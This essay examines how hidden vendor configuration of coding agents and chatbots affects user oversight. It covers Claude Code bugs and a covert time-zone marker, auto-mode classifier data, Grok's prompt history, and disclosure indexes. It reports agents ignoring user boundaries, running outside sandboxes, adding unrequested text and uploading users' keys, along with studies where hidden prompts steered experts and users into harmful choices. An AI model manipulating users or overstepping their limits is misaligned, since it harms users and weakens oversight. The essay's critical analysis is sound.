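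The notes also list faults that had given the agent more freedom than intended. On March 5 Anthropic fixed a fault in the agent's tool for asking the user questions, which could skip the user and run "with empty answers". On April 1 it fixed auto mode "not respecting explicit user boundaries", such as "don't push". On April 17 it fixed a fault that let commands run outside the sandbox, the walled-off area meant to contain them, without a permission prompt. Each has a one-line entry in the changelog that omits how long the fault lasted and how many people it affected. The April 1 fault seems to me at least as serious for supervision as anything in the postmortem, but it drew much less attention.

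### A signal in the date line

In late June 2026, outsiders found that Claude Code had been using its system prompt to send Anthropic information about some users. When a user's traffic went through a proxy or custom gateway (a server between the agent and Anthropic), the software checked whether the computer was set to a Chinese time zone and whether the gateway's address pointed to China or to a Chinese AI lab. It then encoded the answer in the sentence that gives the model the date, using typographical differences so small that the sentence would look ordinary to a person reading the prompt.

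According to The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users*, a Reddit user first exposed the check and dated it to version 2.1.91, released on April 2. Anthropic hadn't mentioned it in that version's release notes and had disguised the code so that a simple text search would miss it. The web developer Thereallo (2026) published a detailed analysis on June 30. Most users probably never sent a signal. Thereallo's own machine, which had no custom gateway, would have produced the normal text.

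Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X that the check was "an experiment we launched in March". It was meant to stop unauthorized resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. He said the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the check, and would remove it in the next day's release.

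The feature was aimed at a problem Anthropic had reported in February. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) said that three Chinese labs had generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Thereallo accepted that a known reseller's address is a useful signal and wrote that the feature was not malicious, but objected to the method. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic's anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) reports that Thereallo thought Anthropic could have sent the same information in an ordinary, documented field and mentioned it in the release notes. Thereallo also thought that the check would mostly catch "normal developers doing weird but legitimate things", and that hiding it made the company's other privacy claims harder to believe.

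The Reddit user who found the hidden check argued that a skilled attacker could trivially get around it. If so, the obvious defense of secrecy, that a documented check is easy to evade, carries less weight. Secrecy may still delay people who aren't looking for a check, and nobody outside Anthropic knows how many resellers this one caught.

This case drew a larger reaction than any other here. Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude Code, according to Shen's *Alibaba bans staff from using Claude Code over Anthropic spyware concerns* (2026). China's National Vulnerability Database told users to uninstall the affected versions or update, according to Tom's Hardware's *China alleges that Claude Code contains backdoors, calls mechanism 'a serious threat'*. "Backdoor" is too strong a word, because a backdoor lets someone in and the finders described a label attached to requests that the user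 was already sending. But users had no way to know that, and as of July 7 Anthropic had published no detailed postmortem, according to Malwarebytes' *Claude Code's hidden tracker was an "experiment," says Anthropic* (2026).

### What the leaked source showed

On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally included internal source code in a release of Claude Code. A spokesperson told Axios that this was a packaging mistake caused by human error and that it exposed no customer data (*Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code*, 2026).

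The code contained dozens of feature flags for capabilities that looked finished but that Anthropic had not released. One was a "persistent assistant" that keeps working in the background while the user is idle. Another let Claude review its latest session and apply the lessons to later conversations. Switching on the persistent assistant for a group of users would change the agent's autonomy more than anything in the postmortem did. But the flag is evidence only that Anthropic could do this. Companies build many features they never ship, and Axios doesn't report that any outside user had the background mode.

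The leak also showed that Anthropic's employees were using a different version of the agent. *What we can all learn from the Claude Code source* (2026), an analysis on a personal website, found that the system prompt for staff differed in structure as well as in which features were on. *Model-Specific Tuning and A/B Testing*, a chapter of an online guide to the code, describes internal A/B tests and staff-only settings, and says that employees try new models before the public gets them. It is normal for a company to test on its own staff first, but the people best placed to notice a fault in the public version were often not using it. Three weeks after the leak, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the public version.

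### Other vendors

Most of these cases involve Anthropic, partly because Claude Code runs on users' machines, where programmers can inspect it, and partly because its source code leaked. Other companies have made similar changes.

In September 2025 OpenAI began routing some ChatGPT messages that seemed sensitive or emotional to a reasoning model or to GPT-5, even if the user had picked another model. This affected paying subscribers who had chosen the older GPT-4o. OpenAI had announced early that month that it would soon route some sensitive conversations this way, giving signs of acute distress as an example. Many people learned of it only later in the month, when they noticed that the replies had changed. Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, explained on X that the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Users therefore had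 to suspect a switch and ask about it to find out whether one had happened.

Cursor released its coding model Composer 2 in March 2026 without naming the model it was built on. A developer spotted an identifier that pointed to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Cursor confirmed that it had used Kimi and said that its own additional training accounted for most of the computing used to train the finished model. Aman Sanger, one of Cursor's founders, said it was a miss not to mention Kimi in the announcement and that the company would name the base model next time.

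Also in March, GitHub's Copilot was found to be adding promotional text to pull requests, which developers use to propose changes to a project. *Do Not Blow Your Cover*, a post on a personal blog, reports that this affected 1.5 million pull requests and that GitHub confirmed the practice and called it "the wrong judgement call." The figure needs a better source, but the case is a good example of an agent adding text that its user hadn't asked for and that colleagues would take for the user's own words.

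### Experiments, defaults, bugs and signals

| Case | Kind | Did users hear of it by the time it took effect? | Effect on autonomy or supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-length test | Experiment | No | Less to check before approving |
| Lower reasoning effort | Default change | Yes, in a dialog | Less thinking before acting |
| 25-word limit | Default change | No | Less explanation during the work |
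| ChatGPT model switching | Default change | In an announcement, not in the conversation | Hard to know which model is answering |
| Copilot's promotional text | Default change | No | Unrequested action in the user's name |
| Discarded reasoning | Bug | No | Agent acts without its earlier reasons |
| Auto mode ignoring boundaries | Bug | No, only when Anthropic fixed it | Agent may do what the user ruled out |
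| Time zone and gateway marker | Covert signal | No | None known |

Cursor's omission about its base model fits none of these kinds. It concerned the model itself, which is not part of behavioral configuration, and nobody has shown that it changed how far the agent acted on its own. The table leaves out the leaked flags because nobody has switched on those capabilities, so there are no users to inform.

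The marker belongs with covert signals, although Shihipar called it an experiment. Its purpose was to identify users, and nobody has described any test groups or a comparison between them. Anthropic did run a real test in April, but it is outside the scope here because it changed the offer and not the agent. Nolan reports that it showed about 2% of new sign-ups a pricing page on which the $20 plan no longer included Claude Code.

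Only a few of these cases bear directly on autonomy, most clearly the auto mode bug, followed by Copilot's additions to pull requests. Lower effort and discarded reasoning bear on it less directly, because they changed how well the agent thought before it acted but not what it was allowed to do. The plan test and the word limit also did not change permissions, but they reduced what the user could check.

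No vendor deliberately and secretly removed a permission prompt in any of the recorded cases. Anthropic listed its small permission changes in the release notes and announced the big one, the August switch to auto mode, a week ahead. It left out prompt text and experiments. I suspect this was more from habit than concealment, because engineers see permissions as features that belong in the release notes but think of prompts as tuning.

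That pattern comes from the cases that outsiders managed to find, mostly by reading software on their own computers.

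## Can people supervise an agent whose configuration they cannot see?

Most people who use a coding agent never inspect its software. They supervise it based on what the vendor has told them and what they have learned from using it.

A developer who leaves Claude Code working while they answer email relies on knowing when it will ask for permission, perhaps before it deletes files but not before it reads them. They also expect it to show certain things, such as a full plan before it starts and a summary at the end. And they need some idea of where it usually fails to know which parts of the work to check closely.

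A vendor can make any of these beliefs false without changing the model. If the agent stops asking for permission before it runs some kind of command, a user who hasn't heard of the change will see no prompt and assume the agent hasn't run that kind of command.

### Mode confusion

Aviation researchers call part of this problem mode confusion. An operator believes an automated system is in one mode when it is in another, and so misjudges what it will do next. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this among airline pilots in the 1990s, when autopilots had gained many modes and could switch between some of them without a pilot's command.

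In January 1992 an Air Inter Airbus A320 flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 people. Investigators thought the crew had probably meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a mode where the same entry meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The display showed "-3.3" for the angle and "-33" for the rate. Airbus later changed it to show all four digits of the descent rate.

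Inadequate documentation can contribute to accidents too. When an Asiana Airlines Boeing 777 hit the seawall short of the runway at San Francisco in 2013, the pilots had not realized that the automatic throttle was no longer controlling the plane's speed. US investigators found that one of several contributing causes was that Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had inadequately described the plane's complex automatic systems.

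Claude Code shows its mode in the status bar, which prevents the simplest kind of mode confusion. But a mode can change while keeping its name, so someone who reads the status bar correctly could still be wrong about what the mode does. Plan mode changed in this way when software replaced prompt text as the means of blocking edits, and when Anthropic capped some users' plans at 40 lines in March.

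An update can also spoil a user's knowledge of where a system fails, even when the update is an improvement. Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this in 2019, in an experiment where people decided whether to accept an AI system's recommendations. After some updates that made the AI more accurate, the person and the AI together did worse, because the new version made mistakes in places where people had learned to trust the old one. The researchers proposed a measure of how well an update fits what users already know:

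compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

Suppose the old system is right in 80 of 100 cases. Its user has learned to recognize the other 20 and corrects every error there, so together they get all 100 right. The new system gets 85 right, but 10 of its 15 errors fall among the 80 cases that the user no longer checks. It still gets 70 of those 80 right, so its compatibility is 87.5%. The user catches five errors and accepts ten, so the team's score drops to 90 even though the AI's own score has gone up.

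The 2019 experiment used a simple recommendation task, and the cockpit research is even older. Both explain how people lose track of a changing system, but we can't infer from them how well people supervise today's agents.

### What users of coding agents do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

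Anthropic interprets this as users moving from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. The data fits that interpretation, but people who stay with a tool for 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

Someone who supervises this way depends on what the agent displays. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases), and they can't correct a misunderstanding they don't see. Hidden reasoning and limits on explanation therefore probably hinder experienced users more than beginners, who are more likely to approve commands one at a time.

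An agent starts some of its own supervision by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. A vendor that tells the agent to ask fewer questions removes some of these stops. People who cannot see that instruction cannot tell whether the agent has no doubts or has been told not to raise them.

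Delegating more work also risks more errors when the user can't judge the result. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) reports on 20 professionals who took the same data-science hiring test with the same agent while thinking aloud. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and they finished less. The sample was small, and the participants chose how much to delegate.

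### Automatic approval becomes the default

Anthropic's switch to auto mode in August 2026 changed the way many people supervise an agent, and the company published its reasons in unusual detail.

Anthropic announced the switch to auto mode a week ahead, put a notice in the product, and let users keep their own choices. Those who had set a different default might be asked once whether they wanted to switch, and a pinned default did not change. Anyone could leave auto mode with Shift+Tab or a menu, and administrators could turn it off for a whole organization. Enterprise customers, and people who used Claude through the API or a cloud provider, had to opt in at first, which gave administrators time to review the change. On October 22 Anthropic added that most of its Claude apps would follow the next week.

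Anthropic justified the switch with data on how people treat permission prompts. People approve 97% of the prompts, but that is weak evidence by itself, since most of the commands are probably safe and a careful person would approve those too. Stronger evidence is that about 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or told the agent not to ask again about a shell command, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed.

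The best evidence is an experiment in which Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research company. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands shown early in a session but only about 5% of those shown after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat.

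The classifier blocked 937 commands, including 800 that testers approved. Testers refused only 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding human review of every command would have raised the number blocked to 943.

These data come from Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in auto mode. It reports that Team and Enterprise customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, which may have made them careless. The announcement doesn't report how often the classifier blocks harmless commands, which a full comparison would need. But even if people working on their own projects caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

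Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence, because users chose the mode and may choose differently for different kinds of work, and a model did the grading. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

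Users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, thirteen times the rate for permission prompts. Many of those rejections are probably requests for a different design, not responses to danger. But they suggest that people read plans and use them to change what the agent does. Anthropic's March test shortened plans for some users without telling them. A hidden change to plans may well reduce supervision more than a hidden change to permission prompts, which users nearly always approve.

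### Believed and real protection

A simple formula separates what a configuration change does to supervision from what the user thinks it does:

harmful actions caught = harmful actions × share shown to the user × share the user catches

The inputs that follow are assumptions, except for the 13.6% and 89%, which come from Anthropic's tests. Over some months, an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. It shows 80% of them to the user in permission prompts, and the user catches half of those, so the user stops 100 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 40.

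Now the vendor lengthens the list of commands that need no approval, and the share shown falls to 40%. The user stops 20. Having heard nothing about the change, they believe they are still stopping 40, so half the protection they are counting on isn't there. More generally:

gap = harmful actions × (old share shown − new share shown) × share the user catches

The same hidden change does more harm to attentive users' oversight, because they were stopping more harmful actions before it. A user who catches only 13.6% of what they see, as the testers did, goes from stopping about 11 harmful actions to about 5.

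In auto mode, the classifier checks all of these actions instead of the user. If it blocks 89% of them, it stops 89, more than twice as many as the attentive user did. A user who caught every one that appeared in the original prompts would stop only 80. An agent can therefore do less harm even when the user approves fewer of its actions.

| Assumed arrangement | Shown to the user | User catches | Classifier blocks | Stopped, out of 100 | User believes |
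|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission prompts | 80% | 50% | No classifier | 40 | 40 |
| Fewer prompts, unannounced | 40% | 50% | No classifier | 20 | 40 |
| Auto mode | 0% | Nothing to review | 89% | 89 | 89 |
| Auto mode, classifier loosened unannounced | 0% | Nothing to review | 60% | 60 | 89 |

In the last row, the vendor has made the classifier more lenient without telling the user. The user is still safer than with prompts alone, but the gap between the user's belief and reality is 29, the largest in the table. When one component does all the checking, a hidden change to it can mislead the user more than a hidden change to the prompts did.

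The 89% also applies only to clearly dangerous commands. Anthropic built the classifier to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It isn't meant to catch a bad design or a misread requirement. It may catch almost none of those mistakes, so catching them again depends on what the user sees and notices.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that an expert who hands tasks to an agent still makes the decisions that matter. In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption by having 50 practitioners of causal inference (the statistics of working out what causes what) analyze data with Claude Code. Each participant estimated an advisory program's effect on farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommended expanding or ending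 the program.

Along the way they faced four analytical decisions, each with two defensible options. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, sets them out:

- measure crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost
- compare the farms' results with statistical adjustments, or compare how their results changed over time
- cover all the cooperative's members, or only the farms enrolled in the program
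- give more weight to farms that produce more, or count every farm equally

For each of these, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favor. A hidden system prompt set this preference. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the prompt also included instructions to stay honest, leave the data alone and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. Everyone used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the agents differed only in their hidden behavioral configuration.

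Participants chose the option the agent favored on 86% of the analytical decisions, where chance would give 50%. Among those who had already taken a side, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that this was 53 percentage points more than when the agent agreed, and that neither research experience nor education nor distrust of AI reliably protected participants from the agent's influence.

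Few participants showed any awareness of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, but nobody suspected that someone had set the agent's preferences in advance.

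The lean on the final recommendation had a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. But in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips for the four earlier decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. An agent can apparently determine a conclusion through the steps that lead to it, without having to win an argument about the conclusion itself.

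The agent did this without deceiving anyone. It made a good case for one option and seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. On 77% of the decisions it gave its view before the participant had taken a position, and on 39% the participant neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Many participants probably had no opinion to abandon, and accepting a sensible suggestion between two defensible options is a reasonable way to save time, so the 86% is less alarming than it sounds. It is still a problem, because a reviewer looking for errors would find none.

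People also did better and faster work with the agent. IT之家 reports serious flaws in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. It also reports a median time of 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it. This comparison should be treated more cautiously than the main result, because the coin flips determined only which way the agent leaned, not who worked without one.

The trial used one task with synthetic data, and its participants knew the methods but not the subject. Almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 people had started. They also explicitly told the agent to take sides, which an ordinary system prompt may not do. But the agent was not neutral without that instruction either. When the researchers assigned it no lean, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. A published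 system prompt would not reveal such a preference, because it comes from the model.

An organization might want to give such an order. Lasser (2026), in *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?*, suggests that companies could write their values into the prompts of every agent their staff use, steering the whole business while leaving each employee free to decide. Lasser sees some benefits in this if the prompts are open. Lasser also considers the trial's task low in stakes and fairly neutral in values, and suggests that people may be harder to influence when a decision matters to them.

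### Advisors with a hidden goal

Nobody in the farming trial did worse by following the agent's bias. By contrast, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested advisors that pushed people toward options that were bad for them, in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*. *PNAS* published the experiment on September 14, 2026.

The 233 participants each considered three hypothetical situations. Some chose a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker, and others chose how to handle an emotional problem, such as a fight with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases included a product that didn't exist and a subscription whose fees would eventually exceed the budget. Participants rated the options, talked with an AI advisor for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

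The advisors all ran on GPT-4o, and the researchers assigned them to participants at random. The neutral advisor had instructions to help the user. A second had a hidden scoring system that gave it 100 points for getting the user to prefer one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third had the same goal and a list of psychological tactics. No participant knew about the hidden goals.

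| Advisor | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful response to an emotional problem | Called the advisor helpful (purchases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% | 97.5% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% | 86.8% |
| Hidden goal and tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% | 78.9% |

(The abstract of the 2025 version gives slightly different shares for purchases, 35.8% with the neutral advisor and 62.3% with the hidden goal.)

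Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) quotes the published paper's estimate that the hidden goals raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* reports this as "about five to eight times more often", which overstates the effect because odds compare the chance that something happens with the chance that it doesn't. By the shares in the table, people switched to a harmful option two to three times as often.

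The tactics barely increased the harm but made the advisor's ulterior motive easier to notice. Among people who discussed purchases with the advisor that used them, 28.9% mentioned signs of such a motive without being asked, compared with 13.2% for the advisor that had only the hidden goal. If that holds more widely, users are less likely to notice hidden instructions that only set a goal than ones that also specify tactics.

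Participants had no money at stake, and the advisors knew the participants' personality profiles. The advisors could only talk, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

Hidden instructions can mislead even professionals on serious questions in their own field. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 225 physicians from 42 countries worked through anonymized neurocritical care cases. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions. They made harmful decisions 2% of the time when the model was instructed to steer them toward the correct options, and 49% of the time when it was instructed to steer them toward harmful ones. Their rate of correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%.

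When the AI had the harmful instructions, 190 of the physicians made at least one harmful decision, and 141 of those reported nothing unusual about the AI. Only two physicians suspected systematic steering. Expertise alone did not help much, and experience gave no clear protection. No real patient was at risk, though, so Lasser may still be right that people resist more when the outcome matters to them.

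No vendor in the recorded cases told its agent to work against its users. The two experiments with harmful goals measure how much damage hidden instructions could do, but not how much they do in ordinary products. The farming trial is closer to everyday use, because a vendor could easily give an agent a mild preference without thinking of it as manipulation.

### Would it help to tell people?

In all three experiments, the participants were unaware of the hidden instructions. The results show that people often fail to notice such instructions, but not that telling them about the instructions would have improved their decisions.

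Research on other kinds of AI influence gives some reason for doubt. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking using biased autocomplete suggestions. Their opinions moved toward the bias, and neither warning them beforehand nor explaining the bias afterwards prevented the shift. Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026) reports that the work appeared in *Science Advances*.

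Disclosure can also change how people respond without improving their judgment. In *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, participants preferred the AI's advice in 53.7% of dilemmas when they didn't know its source and in 47% when they did. Knowing the source made them trust the advice less, although its quality was the same.

A notice about an agent's settings could work differently, because the user can learn from it what to do. Someone who hears that an assistant is biased has to correct for an influence they can't feel, while someone who hears that the agent no longer asks before running database commands can check the database or turn the confirmation prompts back on. Likewise, an analyst who knew that the agent had been instructed to favor one method could have asked for the case for the other. This is plausible, but the autocomplete result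 is a reason not to assume it. Herdağdelen and colleagues' design would test it directly if some participants could see the agent's bias.

Another objection is that users ignore this sort of information. Anthropic's figures on permission prompts and the users who missed the March dialog about reasoning effort lend this some support. If a vendor sent a notice for every feature flag it changed, people would soon dismiss the notices as quickly as they approve commands. But the testers' performance fell as the number of prompts grew, which suggests that the number is a large part of the problem. People do object to plans, which arrive less often and contain more to disagree with. They are more likely to pay attention to a rare notice about a change in when the agent asks for permission than to the fiftieth prompt of the day.

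Some protections don't depend on anyone reading a notice. According to KIberblick, Herdağdelen and colleagues propose that agents give the best argument for each option, or ask for the user's own view first. Turner suggests that users add a similar request to the project's instruction file, asking the agent to spell out its choices and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. If the agent complies, its answers could reveal a bias that nobody has disclosed.

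A notice can be useful even if not every user reads it. Garner Health, one of the customers Anthropic cites, used managed settings to make auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. An administrator making that decision has good reason to read an announcement closely, and can act on it for hundreds of colleagues who never open it. Individual subscribers have no administrator to do this for them.

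## What do vendors publish, and why do they keep the rest secret?

Even an administrator who reads every announcement learns only what the vendor chose to disclose. Vendors differ widely in what they publish, and many publish the prompts for one product but not another.

The table is current as of the second half of 2026, except for Google's entries for its agent, which date from the end of 2025. A dash means the vendor has no known publication of that kind.

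| Vendor | Chat system prompts | Agent prompts | Tool descriptions | Record of changes | Notice of experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | One version of the core prompt | – | – | Dated chat prompts; a Claude Code changelog that left out the 25-word limit | – |
| OpenAI | – | In Codex's open code | In Codex's open code | Edit history of Codex's code | – |
| xAI | Yes, but none newer than late 2025 | In Grok Build's open code | In Grok Build's open code | Edit history of the chat prompts, up to late 2025 | – |
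| Google | – | In Gemini CLI's open code | In Gemini CLI's open code | Edit history of Gemini CLI's code | – |
| Meta | – | – | – | – | – |
| Mistral | – | In Mistral Vibe's open code | In Mistral Vibe's open code | Changelog and edit history | One changelog line |
| GitHub Copilot | In the open code of an editor extension | In the same code | In the same code | Edit history of the extension | – |
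| Cursor | – | – | – | Product changelog | – |

### Anthropic publishes the chat prompt

Anthropic has published system prompts for its Claude chat apps since August 2024. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, runs a program that checks the published prompts daily and archives every change. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) compares the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. The newer prompt had a long ban on reproducing lyrics, which appeared within days of the news that two music publishers were suing Anthropic. It also included instructions to keep answers brief and to give only a high-level summary unless the user asked for more.

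That second instruction is much like the 25-word limit in Claude Code, except that anyone can read it. Opus 4.7 came out on the same day as that limit, with a new chat prompt. Two days later, *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (Willison, 2026) compared that prompt with the old one, but Claude Code's users had no official text to compare.

The published chat prompts are incomplete too. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that they show one version, which Claude uses in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic doesn't publish the versions used when web search is on. The published prompts also don't apply to the API, the interface other companies use to build products on Claude. Willison adds that Anthropic publishes no prompts for two of its agents, Claude Code and Claude Cowork.

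The published prompts for the chat apps are also incomplete. Willison noticed that Fable 5.1 could describe detailed rules for ending an abusive conversation, although its published prompt no longer mentioned them. According to the model's output, the rules came from separate blocks of text for features such as memory, web search and file creation. A model's account of its own instructions is weak evidence, but outsiders had already established in 2025 that the published prompts leave out the tool descriptions.

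Anthropic discloses some defaults in its *Release notes* for the Claude apps, which record that memory was on by default for individual plans in August 2026 and off for Team and Enterprise customers. The entry for Fable 5.1 only announces the model and links to a blog post, so a user who wants to know how the prompt changed has to compare the old and new texts.

### OpenAI publishes the agent's prompt

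OpenAI does nearly the reverse. It released its coding agent, Codex, as open source in April 2025, and Willison (2025) quoted the main prompt the same day in *openai/codex*. A year later, the instructions for GPT-5.5 included the line "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons", except when they were relevant.

Outsiders can read some of the text that affects Codex's autonomy. In April 2026 OpenAI added a `/goal` command, which makes the agent keep working until it judges the goal complete or runs out of its token budget. Willison found that the command works mainly through two public prompt files, which the harness adds at the end of a turn. However, Codex can also take prompts from OpenAI's server, so outsiders can't tell from the public code alone what a particular user is getting today.

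OpenAI doesn't publish ChatGPT's system prompts, but it does publish the *Model Spec* (2025), a long document on how its models should behave. In the October 2025 version, the company commits to "further transparency when we further adapt model behavior in significant ways", and its first example of such an adaptation is a system message. That comes close to accepting a duty to disclose, although OpenAI decides what counts as significant.

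Developers who build on OpenAI's models may not see the full prompt either. In August 2025 Willison found that GPT-5 received hidden text, including at least the current date, even when the developer had supplied a system prompt. According to a leaked copy that Willison thought accurate but could not confirm, the hidden text also set the default level of detail for answers to 3 out of 10.

### The other vendors

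Like OpenAI, Google and Mistral publish the code of their terminal agents but not the prompts of their chatbots. In 2025, Microsoft, which owns GitHub, released the code and prompts of the Copilot Chat extension for its VS Code editor. The release doesn't cover the Copilot agent that runs on GitHub's servers.

Meta publishes neither kind of prompt. In its safety framework, it promises a document describing how it intends its most advanced models to behave, including in agentic settings. Cursor's prompts have become public mostly in fragments, such as the lines OpenAI quoted in its guide to GPT-5.

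Most published agent prompts belong to programs that run on the user's computer, where experts could have inspected the prompts anyway. Outsiders have much less information about agents that run on the vendor's servers.

### How Grok's prompts became public

xAI began publishing its prompts after two embarrassing incidents. In February 2025 a change to Grok's system prompt led the chatbot to briefly censor answers about Elon Musk and Donald Trump spreading disinformation. In May, after another change, Grok started bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI blamed unauthorized edits by an employee both times. After the second incident, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recorded that xAI had put Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub and promised regular updates.

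The public record got its first serious test in July 2025, when Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". Neumann and colleagues reproduce the edits that followed:

- On July 9 xAI deleted a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated.
- On July 12 it added a milder line, which allowed such claims and encouraged "fair and rational criticisms".
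- On July 15 it deleted a passage about dry humor and vulgarity. It also told Grok to rely on its own analysis and not on the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

The last of these edits addressed a fault users had already noticed. When someone asked Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched for what Musk had said. The repository let outsiders see how xAI had tried to fix this and judge whether the new wording worked.

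But the repository also pointed people toward the wrong text. Willison first guessed that the antisemitic posts came from lines in the public prompt, including the one about politically incorrect claims. xAI then blamed different lines, among them "you are not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", which had never appeared in the repository. Willison called xAI's manual updates "clearly not adequate for the job" and suggested publishing each prompt automatically when it goes live. (Another programmer, Ian Bicking, doubted that a prompt could explain the episode by itself, since a small edit wouldn't push other companies' models that far.)

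For about six months, xAI kept its promise to update the repository regularly. It included the prompts for Grok on the web and on X, and even the text that xAI inserts for developers who use its API. But as of September 2026, the repository's GitHub page showed that xAI had last updated the prompts on November 18, 2025, though the Future of Life Institute gives the date as December. Since then xAI has released Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Grok Bot, a set of "always-on agents" with their own computer. Unless the new models use prompts from the previous autumn, the repository no longer shows what users get.

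xAI published its coding agent's prompts after a scandal as well. In July 2026 users discovered that Grok Build could upload the entire directory it was running in to xAI's cloud storage. One user reported that it had taken their SSH keys and password database. xAI disabled the feature, promised to delete the data and released the agent's code, prompts included. Willison noticed that the prompt for its helper agents still told them not to reveal that prompt. The code arrived without its earlier history, so outsiders could read the current instructions but not find out how they had changed.

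### How the indexes measure disclosure

Since July 2025, the Future of Life Institute has tracked which AI companies publish their system prompts. To meet its standard for full transparency, a company must release the exact prompts it uses in deployed systems, keep a version history and explain its main design decisions. The latest edition of the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), with evidence up to June 3, 2026, lists only Anthropic and xAI as publishing any prompts. The other seven companies (OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral) are marked "No transparency". No company had joined Anthropic and xAI since the July 2025 edition. Willison wrote in April 2026 that Anthropic was the only major lab to publish its chat prompts, presumably because he did not count xAI's neglected repository.

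This indicator is a poor guide to what vendors disclose about their agents. OpenAI and Mistral get no credit for publishing the prompts of Codex and Mistral Vibe, while the institute praises Anthropic for "industry-leading transparency" even though Anthropic does not publish Claude Code's prompts. The indicator also has little effect on the overall grades because it is one of ten for information sharing, where xAI gets a D and OpenAI a B-.

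*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of December 31, 2025, with 45 fields of information on each, drawn from public material and correspondence with developers. Only four had a system card (a formal document on an AI system's safety and testing) for the agent itself and not just for its model: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. For 25 agents, the developer disclosed no internal safety results, and for 23 there was no information on third-party testing.

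These figures cover only what developers published, so some may have run safety tests and kept the results private. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but received substantive comments on only four of the agents. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says that many developers focus on the underlying model and disclose little or nothing about the safety of the agent they build on it.

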